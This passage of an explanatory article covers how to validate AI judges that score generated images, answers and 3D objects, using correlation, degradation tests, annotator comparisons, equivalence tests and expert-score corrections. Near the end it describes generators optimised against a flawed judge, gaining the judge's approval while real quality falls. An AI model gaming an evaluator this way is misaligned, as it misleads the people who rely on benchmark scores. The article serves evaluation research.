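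If only 1% of the posters had the wrong date, r would be 0.96. Less serious errors lower r less. If five posters in 100 had a fault for which the experts deducted one point and the judge deducted nothing, r would be 0.99. A promoter who prints only posters that the judge scores 5 would still print all five faulty posters.

### Blind spots, wrong reasons and shared errors

The judge that ignores dates has a blind spot, a kind of error that it misses and the experts catch. Researchers can find a blind spot by checking the judge's scores on the affected posters alone, if someone has recorded which posters those are.

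A judge can also give the right score for the wrong reason. If the weak generators were bad at both layout and spelling, a judge that assessed only layout could still correlate fairly well with the experts' spelling scores. But it would fail on a generator with good layouts and bad spelling. To detect this, researchers need to know which faults the judge found, or they need items with only one of the two faults.

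Errors that the judge shares with the experts are the hardest to find. If the experts hadn't checked the dates either, they would have given the five posters a 5, and r would have been 1.00. A more careful judge that gave those posters a 1 would have had an r of only 0.82. Comparing the judge with these experts can't reveal the problem, however many posters they score, so someone has to bring in other information, such as the actual date of the concert.

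### Planting errors on purpose

In a degradation test, researchers take a good output, add a known error and check whether the judge's score falls. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They collected 750 prompts for images and 600 questions about images, and had Google's Gemini models produce a good image or answer for each. Gemini then made altered copies, for example with a shadow pointing towards the light or a shop sign that read "COEFEE". Human annotators compared the copies with the originals, rejected absurdly obvious errors and put changes that shouldn't affect the score in a separate group. The test has over 4,000 altered outputs and covers 40 kinds of error.

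A correlation study includes only the errors that happen to occur in its sample. If an error appears in 2% of outputs, a sample of 200 will contain about four examples. Khan and colleagues have about 100 outputs for each kind of error, and each output has a nearly identical version without the error, so differences between items can't hide the judge's mistake.

They tested four judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. When a judge scored one image at a time, they counted an error as missed if the score stayed the same. When it also had a correct image for reference, a perfect score for the altered image counted as a miss. When it compared two images, anything other than choosing the good one did. These are the shares of errors missed in generated images:

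| What the judge did | Best judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scored one image | 46.2% | 54.8% |
| Scored one image with a general rubric | 46.2% | 56.3% |
| Scored one image on separate criteria | 33.0% | 46.5% |
| Scored one image with a correct one as reference | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Compared two images on separate criteria | 17.7% | 25.9% |

Scoring one output at a time, which Khan and colleagues describe as the most common method in practice, did worst. The judges did somewhat better on written answers, where they missed between 25% and 48% of the errors with this method.

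The true miss rates may be higher than these. Any change in the score counts as detecting the error, even a rise, and the judges' scores also changed for harmless edits. Without separate criteria, Gemini's score changed for 54% of the images with real errors and 45% of those with harmless edits, so many of its apparent detections may be noise. Comparing two images doesn't avoid this problem. With separate criteria, Gemini chose the good image in 82% of the pairs with a real error, but it also chose one image over the other in about 86% of the pairs with a harmless edit. If it mostly chose the original, it may have been responding to traces of editing rather than to the error.

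In images, the judges had the most trouble with violations of physics and common sense, and the least with clashes of style or unfinished scenes. They sometimes described an error in their written reasons without deducting points for it, mainly when they scored one output at a time. Giving them more time to reason didn't reliably help.

A reference image that is nearly identical to the one being judged can also make an error harder to notice. When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a different but equally correct image, Gemini's miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. The same problem could affect *ChartSync*, whose judge compares each edited chart with a correct version that a good edit should closely resemble.

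To estimate how often a judge will go wrong in ordinary use, a benchmark author needs to know how often it misses each kind of error and how common that error is. A degradation test measures only the miss rate, because the researchers decide how many errors of each kind to plant. If a judge misses half of all wrong dates and 4% of posters have one, it gives 2% of posters an undeserved score. If only one poster in 10,000 has a wrong date, the same miss rate hardly matters.

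### Preferring the answer with more detail

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare written answers about an image. These judges often relied little on the image and favoured the more informative answer, even when they could detect that it contradicted the image. For example, if a photo showed a cup on an otherwise empty table, a judge with this bias would prefer "a blue cup beside a folded newspaper" to "a cup".

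A judge that always chooses the more detailed answer can agree with people quite often. If that answer is the better one in 80% of pairs, the judge will be right 80% of the time without using the images.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct whatever in each answer conflicts with the image. It then merges the corrected answers into one that is accurate and detailed, and compares the original answers with this merged answer. Inventing a newspaper no longer helps, because the merged answer doesn't contain one. BIRCH reduced the bias by up to 17% and improved the judges' performance by up to 9.8%.

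Those are the largest effects. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports smaller improvements for Phi-4-Multimodal, which had less of the bias to begin with, and for older LLaVA models, which understand images poorly. The LLaVA result makes sense because BIRCH helps judges that can see an error but don't act on it, and a judge that can't see that the newspaper is missing can't correct the answer that mentions it.

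*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) altered the question, the image or the answer in a set of more than 1,800 samples and found systematic neglect of images or text across 26 models. A benchmark author can run a crude version of this test by giving the judge the wrong image. If the score stays the same, the judge probably wasn't using the image.

### Nine defects, one at a time

Researchers can also split quality into specific defects and check the judge on each. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *3D-DefectBench* for 3D objects that Roblox's models had generated from short descriptions. Judges answered yes or no for each of nine defects. Five concern geometry, such as missing or fused parts, and four concern texture, such as blur or a misplaced pattern.

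The two 3D artists who wrote the definitions each labelled 129 objects. Trained outside labellers covered 1,006 objects, with five people per object. The human labellers could rotate each object and zoom in, while the judges received a single picture showing six views of it. Some of the defects the judges missed may not have been visible in that picture.

Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is simply Pearson's r with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. They calculated it for each defect and then averaged. A judge that always answers "no defect" gets 0, even if 98% of the objects are fine. They compared one person and 12 judges with the same labels:

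| Labels used as the reference | Defects | One person | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other artist | Geometry | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| The other artist | Texture | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Majority of four outside labellers | Geometry | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Majority of four outside labellers | Texture | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The person does better than the best of the 12 judges every time, even though picking that judge after seeing the results gives the judges a small advantage. Judges can still miss one type of defect much more often than their average across defects suggests. When both artists agreed that part of a texture was misplaced or overlapping, the judges flagged it only 25% of the time on average.

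In another comparison in the study, the strongest judges did better than about 70% of individual outside labellers on geometry and about 75% on texture, measured against the labels on which both artists agreed. But when the reference was the majority of the other outside labellers, a single outside labeller beat every judge. The two comparisons used different objects, which may explain part of the difference. The outside labellers also probably share habits, which count as accuracy when they are compared with each other.

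The choice of labels matters most for texture. The highest agreement any judge reached was 0.41 on texture labels that both artists agreed on, but only 0.17 against the outside labellers' majority. For geometry, it fell from 0.30 to 0.23. On the 129 objects that both groups labelled, their majority verdicts matched for 79% of the geometry labels but only 58% of the texture labels, and the artists found more texture defects. The 0.41 also excludes every case on which the artists disagreed. With those cases included and one artist as the reference, the best texture result was 0.21, so much of the drop from 0.41 to 0.17 comes from disputed cases.

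GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that Zhao and colleagues added after finishing the main study, improved on Gemini 3.1 Pro for geometry but not for texture. On the outside labellers' 1,006 objects, it reached 0.30 for geometry, compared with 0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both models reached 0.17 for texture.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a judge was using the images by removing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the artists fell from 0.30 to 0.10 for geometry and from 0.39 to 0.03 for texture. So although this judge misses many defects, its scores don't come from the description alone.

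### Did the judge find the same errors?

In the scientific-figures study, Oamen and colleagues compared the types of error that GPT-4o and people found in 120 descriptions. They measured agreement with F1, which is twice the number of descriptions both flagged, divided by the number people flagged plus the number GPT-4o flagged. F1 is 1 if both flag exactly the same descriptions.

| Type of error | Flagged by people | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by both | F1 |
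|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 | 0.70 |
| Colour or other visual feature matched to the wrong thing | 68 | 78 | 51 | 0.70 |
| Invented content | 30 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Purpose of the chart missing | 1 | 79 | 1 | 0.03 |

The two values of 0.70 are the highest for any specific error type, but these errors are so common that flagging all 120 descriptions would get 0.63 for wrong numbers and 0.72 for mismatched features. On the Matthews coefficient, where flagging everything gets 0, GPT-4o gets 0.37 for wrong numbers and 0.24 for mismatched features.

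The judge missed 28 of the 30 descriptions in which people found invented content, and flagged a missing purpose in 78 where people found no such error. Its scores still correlated at 0.68 with the human ones. Descriptions that leave out the purpose may well be poor in other ways, in which case some of the judge's low scores were correct but based on the wrong error. A developer who used the judge's error reports to improve a model would put a lot of effort into making it state the purpose of charts and very little into stopping it from inventing content.

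### When the raters can't agree either

A low correlation doesn't prove that a judge has blind spots. In *ManimAgent*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes code for short animations explaining scientific papers. A GPT-5.5 reviewer scores still frames from each scene for logical flow, layout and accuracy. On 37 videos, its scores had a Pearson correlation of -0.17 and a Spearman correlation of -0.20 with the ratings of people who saw neither its scores nor the system version. Its pass-or-fail decisions matched theirs 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

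But the raters agreed with each other no better than chance on whether a video was usable, and the intraclass correlations for their five quality ratings ran from -0.09 to 0.33. Even a perfect judge would have a low correlation with ratings like these. The sample was also only 37 videos, so the 95% interval for the correlation of -0.17 runs from about -0.47 to 0.16. The result gives no reason to trust the reviewer, but it is only weak evidence that the reviewer is bad.

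Jiang and colleagues sensibly based their main claims on human ratings rather than the reviewer's scores. The reviewer also selected which lessons the system stored for later videos, so the videos could have drifted towards whatever it rated highly. The same family of models wrote the code and reviewed the results, so the two steps could also share errors. If GPT-5.5 can't detect overlapping labels, it may produce them and then approve them.

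### How much do the missed errors matter?

Experts miss errors too, so a judge shouldn't be expected to catch everything. Even the two artists who wrote the definitions for *3D-DefectBench* often disagreed. A judge's miss rate for a particular error should be compared with the human miss rate for that error.

Experts often miss errors by accident, and others on the panel can catch them. If each of three experts independently overlooks 30% of wrong dates, all three will overlook only 2.7%. A judge that doesn't check dates will miss every wrong one, even if it is run three times.

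In Zhao and colleagues' study, where the outside labellers could mark a defect as severe, the average judge missed more than half of the severe defects. Averaged over the 12 judges, the share of defects found was 36% for all defects and 43% for severe ones. For texture, it barely changed, from 41% to 44%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no judges recover most of the severe defects. The strongest judges did better than average, but the figures don't support that conclusion for the average judge.

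A judge that misses wrong dates may still rank generators correctly if they all get the date wrong about equally often, but it can fail if they differ. Suppose one generator's posters would average 4.0 if the dates were right, but 10% of them have the wrong date, and the experts give those a 1. Another generator always gets the date right and averages 3.9. The judge scores the first generator higher, by 4.0 to 3.9, while the experts score the second higher, by 3.9 to 3.7.

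Zhao and colleagues compared how judges and people ranked two generators, using 462 descriptions that both generators had turned into objects. According to the human labels, the generators differed significantly on six of the nine defects. Five of the 11 judges agreed with the human labels on which generator was worse for five of those six defects, Gemini 3.1 Pro for four and Mistral Small for none. When the judge's difference also had to be statistically significant, GPT-5.4 did best, with four of the six. The stronger judges were therefore a reasonable guide to which generator was worse on most defects, but not all. Before publishing a ranking, benchmark authors should have people check a sample from each generator for the errors that the judge tends to miss.

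## When can the judge replace the experts, and for how long?

A judge can replace an expert if its scores would serve about as well as another expert's. A high correlation doesn't establish this, because there is no agreed threshold and a single figure for the whole panel doesn't compare the judge with the individual experts it would replace. If a judge passes a proper test, the result applies only to the generators, items and model version tested.

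A small sample of expert scores can correct a much larger set of judge scores, even if the judge is fairly mediocre, so benchmark authors often don't need to replace the experts entirely.

### Leaving one annotator out

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a way to test whether, if one person left the panel, the judge would match the remaining members at least as well as that person did. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

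Suppose three experts give a poster 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives it 3. The researchers leave out the first expert and measure how far the judge and that expert are from the other two, using the root mean square of the gaps:

judge: √((0² + 1²) / 2) = 0.71

first expert: √((1² + 2²) / 2) = 1.58

The judge is closer, so it wins this poster. If they leave out the second expert, who also gave a 3, the result is a tie, which counts in favour of both. They repeat this for every poster and every expert. With invented results for 100 posters:

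| Expert left out | Judge closer | Tie | Expert closer | Judge at least as close | Expert at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 35 | 40 | 25 | 75% | 65% |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 80% |

The next step allows for cost. Because a judge is so much cheaper, Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance from the human's percentage. They suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 10 for crowd workers. The judge beats a person if its percentage is significantly higher than what remains. For expert A,

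t = (0.70 − (0.70 − 0.20)) / (0.78 / √100) = 2.6

where 0.78 is the standard deviation of the results when a win for the judge counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. This gives a p-value of about 0.006. For B, t is 3.9, and for C it is 0. After a correction for running three tests at once, the judge beats A and B but not C. It passes because it has beaten at least half of the experts.

With an allowance of 10 points, the same judge would beat only B and fail. Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models on real data. Nearly all of the models passed on nearly every data set when the allowance was above 30 points, and nearly all failed when it was below 5. Passing at 20 points therefore means roughly that the judge is not much worse than an expert, considering the price. Researchers should choose the allowance before they see the results.

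One of the data sets consists of images of skin lesions. Six trained annotators each gave about 500 scores, from 1 to 6, for features such as colour and asymmetry. The judges were models from 2024:

| Judge | Correlation with annotators (r) | Judge at least as close, on average | Annotators beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 62% | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 71% | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 73% | 4 of 6 |
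| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 81% | 6 of 6 |

The correlations are nearly the same, but one judge beats none of the annotators and another beats all of them. Part of the reason is that each comparison with an annotator counts only as a win or a loss, so a small improvement can turn several losses into wins. The test also penalises a judge for scoring everything too high, which does not lower r. When Calderon and colleagues tested the features separately, all the judges passed on colour but did poorly on shape, so a lab could reasonably use a judge for colour and keep people for shape.

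The test also has weaknesses. Weak annotators are easier to beat, so a pass means little unless the paper also reports how well the annotators agreed with each other. A judge can also do well by giving the most common score. On a set of text summaries, a small Mistral model had a correlation of only 0.12 with people but the highest average percentage of any judge. People had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency, and the model also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rarer scores more weight in such cases. Reporting r alongside the test result would also reveal the problem.

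### Why "no significant difference" isn't equivalence

A small study can miss a large difference between the judge's scores and the experts', so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two are equivalent. Some papers mistakenly conclude that it does.

Suppose a judge scores ten posters 0.8 points higher than the experts on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average difference isn't significant (p = 0.13), but its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.9, so the judge could easily score more than a point too high. With 1,000 posters, the same standard deviation and an average difference of 0.1, the result would be significant (p = 0.04) but almost certainly harmless.

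An equivalence test assumes that the judge's scores differ too much from the experts' unless the data show otherwise. The researchers first choose the largest average gap they could tolerate, say half a point. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out gaps above +0.5 and below −0.5. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside those limits. The ten posters fail because their interval, from −0.1 to 1.7, extends above +0.5, while the 1,000 posters pass with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18.

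Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Judges in Design*, used an equivalence test as one of nine checks on AI judges that scored product sketches. Two experts and three trained novices had scored 934 sketches of milk frothers from 1 to 6 for creativity, uniqueness, usefulness and drawing quality. Three experts had scored a second set of 143 smartphone holder sketches. Most of the AI judges received written descriptions of nine example sketches, with scores on which the experts agreed.

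The other checks covered kappa, the intraclass correlation, the average error, the average difference and its spread, rank correlation, overlap between the top-rated sketches, and an ordinary test for a difference. For most of them, a judge passed if its result with an expert was no more than 20% worse than the two experts' result with each other. These are the average numbers of checks passed, out of nine, by a judge based on OpenAI's o3:

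| Quality | Against Expert 1 | Against Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frothers: drawing quality | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| Frothers: uniqueness | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Frothers: creativity | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Frothers: usefulness | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Phone holders: uniqueness | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Phone holders: technical goodness | 5.0 | 7.3 |

On creativity, the judge's kappa with Expert 2 in the first run was 0.24, the same as between the experts, and its average error was smaller than theirs (1.08 points against 1.26). Edwards and colleagues reasonably call this expert-level agreement. But a kappa of 0.24 is very low, which means the judge only had to match the agreement between two people who hardly agreed about creativity. A judge can reach "expert level" most easily on the qualities where experts agree least. The judge did worst on usefulness, where the frother experts agreed best.

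The equivalence test was easy to pass. One novice passed even though their creativity scores agreed with Expert 1's no better than chance (kappa = −0.01) and were 0.88 points higher on average. With about 875 sketches, the 90% interval for that gap runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.98, just inside the one-point limit.

Edwards and colleagues chose a limit of one point because the experts' scores for a sketch typically differed by about that much. But the test measures the average gap over all the sketches, where most individual disagreements cancel out. The two experts' averages for creativity were only 0.20 apart, so a limit of about a quarter of a point would have been more appropriate. Even with a stricter limit, passing the test would not show that the judge can tell good sketches from bad ones, because a judge that gave every sketch the experts' average score would also pass.

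### Comparing generators with judge scores

When a benchmark compares generators, an offset that favours one of them creates a false difference, and collecting more images only makes that difference look more certain.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured this risk in simulations for evalstats, a free statistics package for AI evaluations. The simulations compared groups of equally good outputs and counted how often a biased judge's scores differed significantly between them. An accurate test should find such a difference 5% of the time. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, including weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation, these false positives were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90. Their rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On yes-or-no scores, higher kappa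 reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

It seems odd that better agreement could make things worse. The likely reason is that random error hides bias. Suppose two generators are equally good, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge scores the first generator 0.2 points too high. With 200 images from each:

| Judge's random error | Correlation with true scores, within a generator | Chance of a false positive |
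|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.3 points | 0.96 | 48% |

The second judge is better at scoring individual images, but its small bias is easier to detect, and the test reports it as a difference between the generators. With 2,000 images from each generator, even the first judge would produce a false positive 99% of the time. (Simulated judges without a bias stayed at 5%, so high agreement isn't harmful in itself.)

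Arawjo also gives an example with real scores. Trained raters scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language-model judges scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. In a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters' scores, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement. But across all 860 essays, the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. On a benchmark, judges' scores could likewise differ significantly between two generators with different house styles even when human experts' scores do not.

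### Correcting the judge with a few expert scores

The usual remedy is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge scores everything, experts score a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (expert score − judge score) on the sample

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 images from each of two generators from 0 to 100, and experts score 50 of each, chosen at random:

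| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, 1,000 images | 78 | 74 |
| Expert minus judge, 50 images | −6 | +1 |
| Corrected average | 72 | 75 |

The judge puts A ahead by 4 points, while the corrected scores put B ahead by 3. B's lead is uncertain because the correction uses only 50 expert scores per generator. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to 7 points. The judge's uncorrected scores would have given A a seemingly conclusive but wrong lead of between 2 and 6 points. With 200 expert scores per generator, the interval for a 3-point lead would be about 0.5 to 5.5, enough to put B first.

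If we subtracted the judge's average error and then treated all 1,000 scores as expert scores, the result would look far too precise. A refined version of the method gives the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the experts' scores, so a bad judge does little harm to the estimate.

This gives the correlation a practical meaning: it determines how many expert scores the judge saves. If experts score *n* of *N* items, the corrected average is about as precise as one based on this many expert scores alone:

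*n* / (1 − r² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

With 50 expert scores and 1,000 judge scores:

| r | Equivalent number of expert scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 217 |

Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4, or an r of about 0.63, and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using. The correlation must be computed within each generator, since a pooled figure can be much higher and would exaggerate the savings.

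On the essays, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of the essays scored by people, it found a significant difference in 5%.

The method requires the experts to score a random sample of images. If they score only the images that look interesting, the judge's average error on those images may not apply to the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert scores per generator, on items that nobody used to tune the judge's prompt. The correction moves the judge's scores towards the panel's, so it can't remove an error that the experts share with the judge.

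### Checking for favouritism

Authors who introduce a new generator and also choose the judge have reason to check whether the judge favours their work. *LogiShot* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for a system that generates the next shot of a video so that it follows logically from the previous one. Two annotators scored the outputs of LogiShot and three rival methods for 150 cases, without knowing which method had made each video. Guo and colleagues then subtracted the human scores from the judge's, separately for each method.

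They report these gaps for logical correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the result of applying the correction formula to their figures. The result is approximate because the 150 cases were split equally among five types of story rather than drawn as a simple random sample.

| Method | Judge's average, 800 videos | Judge minus people, 150 videos | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
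| LogiShot | 0.909 | +0.064 | 0.845 |
| VANS | 0.834 | +0.064 | 0.770 |
| StoryMem | 0.790 | +0.061 | 0.729 |
| MLLM+I2V | 0.810 | +0.124 | 0.686 |

The judge was too generous to every method, but no more so to LogiShot than to VANS or StoryMem. It was about twice as generous to MLLM+I2V, which made LogiShot's lead over that method look smaller than it was. So the judge's bias, if anything, worked against LogiShot, the paper's own method.

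The judge also ranked MLLM+I2V above StoryMem, while people ranked StoryMem higher. Guo and colleagues treat this as a minor swap because the intervals for the two methods' human scores overlap, and those scores don't settle which method is better. It is much clearer that the judge inflates MLLM+I2V's scores more than StoryMem's. The interval for the gap between judge and human scores runs from 0.101 to 0.149 for MLLM+I2V, and from 0.039 to 0.083 for StoryMem. A paper that mainly claims one of these two methods beats the other shouldn't rely on this judge without a correction.

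### Why a validation expires

An unchanged judge can stop agreeing with experts when the items it scores change. *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists* reports that Q-SiT, a model trained to score image quality, reached a correlation of 0.85 with human scores on the AIGIQA-3K benchmark but only 0.34 on ImageReward. The paper interprets this as a failure to generalise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because general-purpose judges also did much worse on ImageReward. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.72 on AIGIQA-30K, a benchmark closely related to AIGIQA-3K, and 0.32 on ImageReward. Noisier ratings or a narrower range of quality in ImageReward could have lowered every judge's correlation.

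A third test, on edited photographs, gives stronger evidence against Q-SiT. When choosing the better of two edits, it agreed with people only 22% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o agreed with them 64% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%, so the human preferences were predictable. Q-SiT's excellent result on another kind of image didn't carry over to edited photographs.

New generators can have the same effect. *GenEval* (2023) checks whether generated images contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position. It scores them with an object detector rather than a vision-language model, but it validates the scores in the usual way, by comparing them with human judgments. The detector agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between annotators.

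Three years later, *EPIC* (2026), which presents a way to help image generators handle complex prompts, reported that the benchmark had drifted. GPT-5.5 checked the 227 EPIC images that GenEval's scorer had failed and judged 190 of them correct. If that is right, most of EPIC's remaining "errors" on the benchmark were scoring mistakes. *EPIC* relied mainly on GenEval 2, a 2025 successor designed to deal with this drift.

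Their audit is suggestive but limited. It used another model instead of people, and it covered only the failed images, so it can't show how many bad images the scorer passed. EPIC also scored lower than some rivals on the original GenEval, so its developers had a reason to look for faults in that benchmark. Still, one would expect some deterioration. When a generator makes many real mistakes, a scorer's occasional false alarms hardly matter. As the real mistakes disappear, the false alarms remain and make up a growing share of the failures.

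A changed judge model is easier to notice. Companies regularly update or withdraw the models that benchmarks use, and a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. In the sketch study, Edwards and colleagues gave the same kind of prompt to OpenAI's o1 and its successor, o3. On technical goodness, the number of checks passed against Expert 2 rose from 2.7 with o1 to 7.3 with o3. On the drawing quality of the frothers, the number passed against Expert 1 fell from 8.0 to 4.3. Anyone who had validated o1 for drawing quality and then switched to o3 could not have detected this drop from the scores alone.

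Optimisation against the judge may be the most serious problem. Developers can use a judge's scores to train a generator, or keep whichever version scores highest. Suppose the poster judge that overlooks wrong dates supplies the training signal. Training then doesn't reward correct dates, so it will favour changes that make the posters prettier even if they also scramble the dates more often. If the share of otherwise perfect posters with a wrong date rises from 5% to 40%, the experts' average falls by 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while the judge's average stays the same. The original correlation can't reveal this fall because it came from posters made before the training.

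Some researchers now look for such side effects directly. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which trains image generators with feedback from a critic model, has a separate vision-language model answer four yes-or-no questions about every image to detect styles that the prompt didn't request. This can catch habits the researchers thought of in advance, but somebody has to look at the images to find the others.

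### Checking again

A benchmark that stays in use needs repeated checks, and one set of items can't cover everything that might change.

To detect changes in the judge, the organisers can keep a fixed set of items with expert scores and have the judge rescore it whenever the model or the prompt changes. They should compare the new scores with the experts' as well as with the old judge's, because a judge can reproduce its own scores and still be a bad one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 written answers three times each. One gave identical scores all three times on 97% of the answers and the other on 92%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. The human raters agreed almost perfectly, so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the low correlations.

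Each new generator needs its own random sample for experts to score blind, because the fixed set contains only old outputs and can't show how well the judge scores a new generator's outputs. With the figures above, a sample of 50 images would measure the judge's average error on that generator to within about 3 points. That is precise enough to detect a serious bias, but not to rank two leading generators that are 2 points apart. Including some items that earlier experts scored would also show whether the panel has become stricter or more lenient.

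Neither set should be available to people who tune the judge or train generators. Arawjo warns that adjusting the prompt after seeing even a few disagreements makes the judge look better on those items than it will be on others. After any such adjustment, the organisers need fresh expert scores.

Some events justify a check ahead of schedule. For example, a check is due if a generator's developers trained it with the same judge or a closely related model, or if the top score is close to the maximum, where the judge's mistakes may account for most of the missing points. It is also due if a second judge from a different company starts to rank a particular generator much higher or lower than the first does. Such a disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, but it takes little work to find, and the organisers can use it to choose which images to send to the experts first. Those images should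 be in addition to the random sample, because a correction based on them alone would be biased.
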